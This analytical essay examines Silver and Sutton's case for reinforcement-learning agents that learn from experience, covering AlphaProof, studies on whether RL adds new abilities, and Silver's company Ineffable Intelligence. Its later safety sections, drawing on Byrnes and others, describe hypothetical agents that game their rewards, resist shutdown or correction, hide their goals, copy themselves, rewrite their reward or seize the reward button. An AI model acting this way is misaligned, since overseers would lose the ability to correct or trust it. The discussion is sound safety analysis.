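Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Silver advised the project. He and Sutton write that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof was trained. The team first trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof, which combined another pretrained language model with AlphaZero's algorithm, then searched for steps that would prove or disprove each statement. Whenever Lean confirmed a proof, the team used that proof to train the language model, which could then tackle harder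 problems. Lean checks proofs independently of the network, just as the rules of Go determined whether AlphaGo Zero had won.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The systems worked under easier conditions than the contestants in some respects. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on a problem, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest on variations of the problems that it generated itself.

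The figure of 100,000 proofs understates how much AlphaProof relied on human work. It leaves out the text used to train both pretrained models and the million problems, which gave the system a ready-made supply of questions worth answering. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof did not begin with random moves. According to Nature Asia, the team acknowledged in its November 2025 *Nature* paper that the system had limitations on difficult problems outside the competition style.

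AlphaProof is good evidence that imitation alone is not enough, but it doesn't show that AI should do without human data, because it depended on such data. Silver and Sutton defend something close to the first claim. They expect agents to learn "predominantly" from experience, and they leave room for a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of autonomous learning. They also point out that human data and experience overlap. For example, a dog learns only from experience, but that experience includes people.

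### Does RL teach language models anything new?

If experience takes AI beyond human data, RL should give a language model abilities it lacked after pretraining. Researchers test this by letting the model try each problem k times and counting the problems it solves at least once, a measure called pass@k. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If RL raises the score for a single try but not for 256, it has mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

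Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on hard mathematics problems and measured the share of the training problems that it solved:

| Stage | Solved in one try | Solved in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 9.9% | 67.2% |
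| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% |

RL more than quadrupled the model's success rate on a single try, while the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. Given many tries at a 30-problem mathematics contest, a related RL model solved 19 problems, and the model it started from solved the same 19 plus four more.

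This is partly because of how the model is trained. In one common method, the model answers a problem several times and learns from the difference between each answer's reward and the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. With eight tries and a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each, all eight are wrong more than 99% of the time.

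Yue and colleagues add that language offers far more possible actions than Go. Pretraining makes the search manageable by steering the model towards sensible text, but it also keeps the model close to what it would have written anyway. They suggest, citing Silver and Sutton, that longer interaction with an environment could overcome this limit. Their result weakens the claim that RL on language models had already begun to move beyond human data, but it leaves open whether a different kind of RL could.

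Yang (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What Outcome RL Buys*, based on 20 released RL models. These models scored higher mainly because they finished within the length limit or made fewer mistakes. Solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the RL models had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up.

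The best evidence on the other side comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems that take 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, produced real gains even with 128 tries per problem. It also helped on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the model could almost never solve before. RL on problems of 2 to 10 operations made the model more reliable on them but did not widen the set of problems it could solve.

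In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much the model had seen of a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, during pretraining. When the new setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on the longest problems. RL can therefore build new abilities if pretraining gives the model something to start from, and each new ability may help it learn the next.

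*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes language models that learned from human chess games and then practised on chess puzzles by RL. Models that predicted human games better also did better after a given amount of RL, and models with more pretraining improved faster. This shows that human data can make experience more productive for language models, but not that pretraining is indispensable, since AlphaZero mastered chess without human games.

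### The evidence of 2026

All these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, and by late 2026 LLM-based agents were solving problems that no person had solved. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours and that a computer checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

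The proof was new, whoever deserves credit for the method. Systems that start from human data can therefore help produce knowledge that the data did not contain, which removes one reason for the strong claim. The weak claim still stands, because these agents did much more than imitate. They could try many approaches and check the results, much as Silver and Sutton recommend. Mathematics also suits this approach unusually well, because a computer can check a proof in a way that nobody can check a new drug.

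The claim that progress from human data was slowing has held up less well. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the record of its models' loss on its own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

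This counts against anyone who expected progress from pretraining to stall, but it does not directly refute Silver and Sutton. They wrote in 2025, during the slower period, and about progress from human data alone. We can't tell from a falling loss whether the improvement came from more human text, machine-made text or better training methods. A model can also predict code well without discovering anything. But if the chess result holds for larger models, better pretraining would also make later RL more effective, and developers would have less reason to give up pretraining.

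### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company is taking a more radical approach than his essay proposed. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round ever. Its stated mission is to create superintelligence, and it is committed to doing so through RL. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, adds that Google will supply its computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

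The clearest descriptions of the method come from investors, who have a stake in making it sound bold. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for the venture capital firm Sequoia, says Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge, from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs, through its own experience. They promise "No pre-training. No imitation." Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* also describes a system that does not rely on human data. Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence* is slightly more cautious and contrasts learning from interaction with extrapolating from what people have produced.

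If these descriptions are accurate, the company has adopted the strong claim. It also seems to have moved away from learning in the real world. Huang and Lin describe an agent learning "in a world built to teach it", and Lightspeed mentions "engineering environments", both of which suggest simulation. Yet Silver and Sutton had said that the first era of RL stalled because of the gap between simulation and reality.

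Simulation is attractive because it is fast. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in days, while a drug trial can take years. But a simulated world contains only the physics that its builders put in. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. Inside a simulator, it could at best recover the laws that the programmers wrote, and it would need real experiments to find out whether they were right. Mathematics does not have this problem, because a proof checker can verify a proof without physical experiments. Marcus's objection to AlphaGo Zero also applies to simulators, because people who design a world to teach certain things build in some of their own knowledge.

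Language raises another difficulty. Agents that have never seen human text might invent a way to communicate, but they could not arrive at English, because its words are human conventions. A superlearner would have to learn from people at some point to be useful to them. It could do so as Silver and Sutton's dog does, by treating people as part of its environment, but then "no human data" would mean only that the agent does not begin by imitating people.

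Junhyuk Oh, one of the new cofounders, will run the company's RL work. In 2025 he published *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* in *Nature* with Silver and other colleagues. Researchers normally write the rule by which an agent turns experience into better behaviour. In this work, a second network supplied the rule instead, and the team adjusted that network according to how much reward many agents collected when they used it. This takes the Bitter Lesson a step further, since experience shapes how the agent learns as well as what it learns. People still chose the training environments and the measure of success.

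Kahn thinks Oh's arrival suggests that the company will try to automate some of its own research in this way. In September 2026 Ineffable confirmed the hires but declined to comment further, and Kahn reported no results from the superlearner.

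## Could rewards measured in the world keep such an AI safe?

An agent that learns from experience pursues whatever its reward measures, so its safety depends on who sets the reward and whether they can change it later. Silver's public position on this changed a good deal between 2022 and 2025.

### From any target to the user's target

In February 2022, Raia Hadsell, DeepMind's director of robotics, asked on *DeepMind: The Podcast* where a reward good enough to drive all learning would come from. Silver thought this was not quite the right question. According to the transcript, he said that almost any reward might work if the environment was complex enough. He added that there could be many forms of intelligence, "each of which is optimizing for its own target", such as AIs that control satellites, sail boats or play chess.

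This fits the reward-is-enough hypothesis, under which even an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles could become highly intelligent. But if almost any reward can produce a capable agent, such an agent could have almost any goal, including one disastrous for people. The standard example is an AI so good at making paperclips that it turns the whole Earth into them.

By April 2025 Silver's answer had changed. In their essay, Silver and Sutton accept that people do not seem able to steer an AI towards whatever they want if it pursues one fixed signal. They propose making the reward depend on the user's goal and change with the user's feedback.

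### How the reward would adapt

Silver and Sutton call a reward grounded if it comes from measured consequences, for example when people rate a cake they have eaten. A climate agent's reward could depend on carbon dioxide levels, and a language tutor's reward on exam results.

Silver and Sutton suggest connecting these signals to what a user wants through a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user can then say how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network.

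Silver and Sutton call this a bi-level optimisation but give no formula, so the following is a reconstruction. Here φ stands for the reward network's parameters, R_φ for the reward it computes, F for the user's total feedback, and hₜ for everything the agent has observed and done up to step t, including the user's request.

Lower level: π_φ = the policy that maximises the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ R_φ(hₜ)

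Upper level: choose φ to maximise the expected value of F when the agent follows π_φ

At the lower level, the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. At the upper level, a separate process searches for the reward function that leads to the best feedback. In practice, both would run at the same time, with the network changing slightly each time the user reacted to the agent's actions. One complaint could change the reward for every later step, which is how Silver and Sutton hope a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of learning.

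In a footnote, they say the scheme could also be seen as one where human feedback is the agent's one overall reward, and the agent constructs the lower-level reward for itself as a way of earning it. The difference matters for safety because an agent that is itself trying to get good feedback has a direct reason to influence the person who gives it. In both versions, though, the final standard is the feedback the system records, which may differ from what is good for the user.

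### Silver's case for safety

Silver discussed the idea with the mathematician Hannah Fry, the podcast's host, in an episode released on 10 April 2025. A user who wanted to be healthier might start with an agent that tracked resting heart rate. If the user then told it that anxiety mattered too, the system would add anxiety to its measures. Fry pointed out that the surest way to minimise someone's resting heart rate is to bring it to zero.

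Silver replied that the user could tell the system they were starting to feel uncomfortable. Similarly, he said the paperclip maker would change course once the paperclips began to upset people, if its overall goal was to support human well-being and it understood people's signals of distress and happiness. He also said that he did not want to claim "we have the answers", and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

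The answer works for harms that build up slowly and that people can notice, but not for Fry's example, because a user whose heart has stopped cannot give feedback.

Silver and Sutton claim three safety benefits for agents that learn from experience:

- **Adaptation.** A fixed system may fail when the world changes, for instance in a pandemic. A learning agent can adjust, work around broken hardware, and change its behaviour when it notices that people are worried or unhappy.
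- **Correctable rewards.** People can often fix a bad reward function step by step, as they do when they set goals for each other and find someone gaming the system. Silver and Sutton say that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.
- **A natural brake.** Physical experiments take time. Even if AI designs a drug, people still have to test it in trials, and such delays may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

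They also concede that learning from experience will increase some risks. Agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and systems that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. Silver had already signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

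### The tracker and the paint shaker

Suppose a fitness agent's daily reward is the user's steps, in thousands, plus their hours of sleep, and a tracker counts the steps. On a day without tampering, the user walks 8,000 steps and sleeps seven hours. But the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker and register, say, 40,000 steps. Steven Byrnes (2025) suggests this trick in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

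The user complains, and the upper level responds by cutting the weight on steps from 1 to 0.1:

| Day | Reward before the complaint | Reward after the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 8,000 steps, 7 hours | 8 + 7 = 15 | 0.8 + 7 = 7.8 |
| Shaken tracker: 40,000 steps, 7 hours | 40 + 7 = 47 | 4 + 7 = 11 |

No weight on steps rewards real steps without also rewarding fake ones. If the weight is w, the shaker scores 32w more than the honest day, so cheating still gets more reward whenever w is above zero. At zero, the agent has no reason to encourage walking, and below zero it has a reason to discourage it.

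Besides changing weights, the network that Silver and Sutton describe might learn that 40,000 steps with a resting heart rate are suspicious and stop counting them. That would stop this trick, but the agent would still gain from any trick the network had not learned to detect. The Go experiments with KataGo are a partial parallel, because training the program against a known attack stopped that attack, but researchers could usually train a new one. An agent looking for ways to fool its reward network would be in the same position as those researchers, although it would have no reason to look if honest work brought the most reward.

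Specification gaming, or reward hacking, occurs when an agent scores highly on the reward as written while defeating the reward's purpose. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

### Why correction might stop working

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably take the form of RL agents, but he thinks their plan for controlling such agents would fail, even with considerable refinement.

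Besides specification gaming, Byrnes describes goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. This can happen because the agent judges a plan in advance with its learned value function and receives the actual reward only after it has acted. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug. They would find the drug very rewarding, but they judge the plan to be bad and never try it. Some alcoholics even take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, changing their own reward to suit the goal they already have. That is good for them, but designers might not want an AI to protect its current goals from their changes in the same way.

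An agent that keeps learning corrects most such mistakes, because it tries the plan, gets a poor reward and updates its estimate. Byrnes makes an exception for situations the agent deliberately avoids and for actions that nobody can undo. If an agent copies itself to another computer or rewrites its reward function, a low reward afterwards comes too late to correct the mistake.

Today developers handle both problems by watching what an agent does, switching it off if they don't like the result, and changing the reward or the training. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while and to produce impressive, profitable systems. But an agent good enough at planning will also plan for being switched off or changed, just as people pack a lunch when they expect the cafeteria to be closed. It could hide what it was trying to do until nobody could stop it. Developers might see early signs of this,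 but they would probably train away the visible behaviour and believe they had solved the problem.

Silver and Sutton count an agent's ability to work around malfunctioning hardware as a safety benefit. The same ability would also help the agent work around an off switch, unless it had a reason to treat the two differently.

Byrnes argues that an agent can know what people feel without caring about it, so detecting distress would not by itself give such an AI a reason to help. Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream can learn what he wants and how to get ice cream without wanting to help him. Most people have social instincts that add some concern for others, and language models get much of their apparent kindness by imitating human text. An RL agent that starts without human data would have neither those instincts nor that text to imitate. If its reward depended on happiness signals,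 it could earn high reward by forcing people to produce them or by altering people so that they do.

Byrnes treats the bi-level scheme as a more sophisticated version of the same plan. He imagines an upper level that chooses weights for 100 measured signals, such as body mass index or company profits. He calls the set of possible reward functions a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if all of them lead to dangerous behaviour, a better way of choosing among them does not help.

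The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but Byrnes supports the premise with examples instead of a proof. The fitness example shows that every positive weight can reward cheating in one simple family of reward functions, but not in every function a large neural network could compute. The burden of proof is still mainly on Silver and Sutton, because they name no reward function that would be safe to maximise and no way for the upper level to find one before the agent can resist correction.

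Shorter-term goals would reduce the danger, because an agent that only cared about the next hour would have little reason to seek lasting control. But they would remove the ability to plan over months, which is one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's agents. Silver and Sutton see effective strategies that people don't understand as a source of discovery. Byrnes points out that other DeepMind researchers, in work on a method called MONA, treat such strategies as a hazard to prevent.

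### Replies to the objection

Sutton rejects the fear behind such arguments. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton noted that these AIs do not exist yet and asked whether the threat is a property of them or something people project onto an unfamiliar "other". That is a fair warning against assuming hostility. But Sutton and Silver predict what future agents will be able to do by reasoning about the agents' algorithms, and Byrnes predicts the agents' goals in the same way. If Byrnes's predictions fail because the agents don't exist yet, so do Sutton and Silver's.

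One of Byrnes' readers suggested that an agent's values might form while it is still too weak to force people to approve of it. Any early attempt would fail and bring negative feedback, so the agent would learn not to try. Byrnes replied that AlphaZero learns early in its chess training that losing its queen is bad, yet later discovers positions where giving up the queen wins. An agent that keeps exploring can likewise discover that a strategy that used to fail now works.

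His answer is strong when applied to the kind of agent Silver wants, which never stops learning, but weaker if the agent at some point prevents further changes to its own values. Early training would then matter a great deal, but the agent would keep only the values it had actually learned by then, which might not be the ones its designers intended. The reader who raised this possibility was not reassured by it either, and expected the agent to learn a complicated stand-in for human approval that would fail in unfamiliar situations.

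Another reader hoped that specification gaming would hold back capabilities as well. A research agent that learns to write convincing but false papers is useless, so developers might have to solve the problem before they could build anything very powerful. Byrnes replied that developers could give a person a reward button to press only when sure of the result. If the task was to earn a billion dollars, the person could wait until the money was in the bank. This would work well until the agent could seize the button.

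The button is very close to a grounded reward, since a person presses it after seeing the consequences. Such a reward makes an agent better at getting real results, but it doesn't stop the agent from taking control of the measurement if that becomes easier than doing the work.

Byrnes still thinks a solution probably exists. On his account, the human brain is a kind of RL system, and some highly capable people also care about others, so some reward function must be able to produce compassion in a capable learner. Nobody yet knows how the relevant part of the brain's reward works, and he expects it to look very different from Silver and Sutton's proposal.

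### How accurate does the reward have to be?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a small error in the reward can sometimes produce the worst possible behaviour. The error they study is rewarding a means as if it were an end. Users therefore can't assume that a roughly correct reward will lead to roughly good behaviour while they improve it.

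Their example has three states. In the waiting state, the agent earns 0 and can try to leave. If it succeeds, it reaches a halfway state, where it earns −1 per step and can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal, where it receives a large reward and returns to the waiting state. Suppose the goal reward is 100 and each attempt to leave the waiting state has a 1% chance of success. A round trip then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

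The halfway state has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is only one step away. Its value is about 97 points higher than that of the waiting state. Now suppose the reward function is slightly wrong and mixes 94% of the true reward with 6% of the value. The halfway state then pays about 4.9 instead of −1, while the other two rewards hardly change:

| Behaviour | True reward per step | Mixed reward per step |
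|---|---|---|
| Keep making round trips | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the halfway state | −1 | 4.9 |

An agent that maximises the mixed reward stays halfway forever, and no policy earns less true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens with any fixed share of value in the mix, however small, if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

This matters for Silver's proposal because many of the signals he mentions are means to other ends. People care about step counts and resting heart rate mostly because they expect them to lead to good health. Feedback can also confuse means with ends. A student may be delighted with a lesson because they expect it to lead to a good exam result. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps by what they expect to follow, a common method of learning rewards from their choices recovers the value of each state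 instead of its reward.

They also describe an earlier experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key it needed, but stayed at the top because being near there kept earning it reward. In a hypothetical case, an AI therapist treats someone who washes their hands compulsively. It earns reward each time the patient holds off for a minute, so it never helps them build up to longer periods, and curing them would end the reward.

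The theorem covers only the three-state example and a fixed reward function. Silver's system could change the reward when someone complained. Marklund and colleagues expect the therapist's provider to do this, though another flaw might then appear. Their result therefore doesn't rule out correcting the reward, but it makes correction more urgent, because a reward function that is nearly right may give no protection until it is corrected.

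### Safety inside a simulation

Silver and Sutton based their case for three safety benefits on agents that learn in the real world. Ineffable Intelligence plans to train its agents in simulations, which weakens most of that case.

In simulation, the natural brake largely disappears and returns only when the agent has to check its results against the world. Users would also find it harder to correct the agent, because they cannot comment on millions of simulated days. Programs or other agents would have to stand in for them, and the feedback would be only as good as the designers' model of people. Adaptation is affected least, provided the agent keeps learning after it leaves the simulation, but it would still have to learn from real people what distresses them.

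Simulation has a safety advantage, however. An agent that wrecks a simulated world harms nobody, and its designers can restart the simulation to reverse some actions that would be irreversible in the real world.

In April 2026, Silver said in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* that simulations would let his team see how agents treat others, including lesser intelligences. This is sensible to test, because people might one day be the lesser intelligences. Treating weaker agents well with nothing to gain from them is better evidence of concern than cooperating with equals. But an agent may behave well because it can tell that someone is watching. And if the team finds cruelty, training it away relies on the method of correction that Byrnes expects to fail with a capable enough planner.

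The company's investors say they also raised the subject. Ravi Mhatre of Lightspeed told WIRED that Silver's approach might produce better-aligned AI because it depends less on learning from human behaviour. Byrnes draws the opposite conclusion, since he thinks today's language models seem kind mainly because they imitate people. Leaving out human data removes examples of cruelty as well as kindness, but Mhatre did not explain where good behaviour would come from instead.

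Index Ventures reports that it "pushed hard on governance" and was impressed by Silver's answers, but does not say what they were. It quotes him as saying that the company should represent "the best of humanity, for humanity". Silver also told WIRED that he would give any money he makes from his stake to charity. That reduces his own financial incentive to take risks, but not his investors'. Neither he nor they have publicly explained what reward the superlearner will maximise or who will be able to change it.
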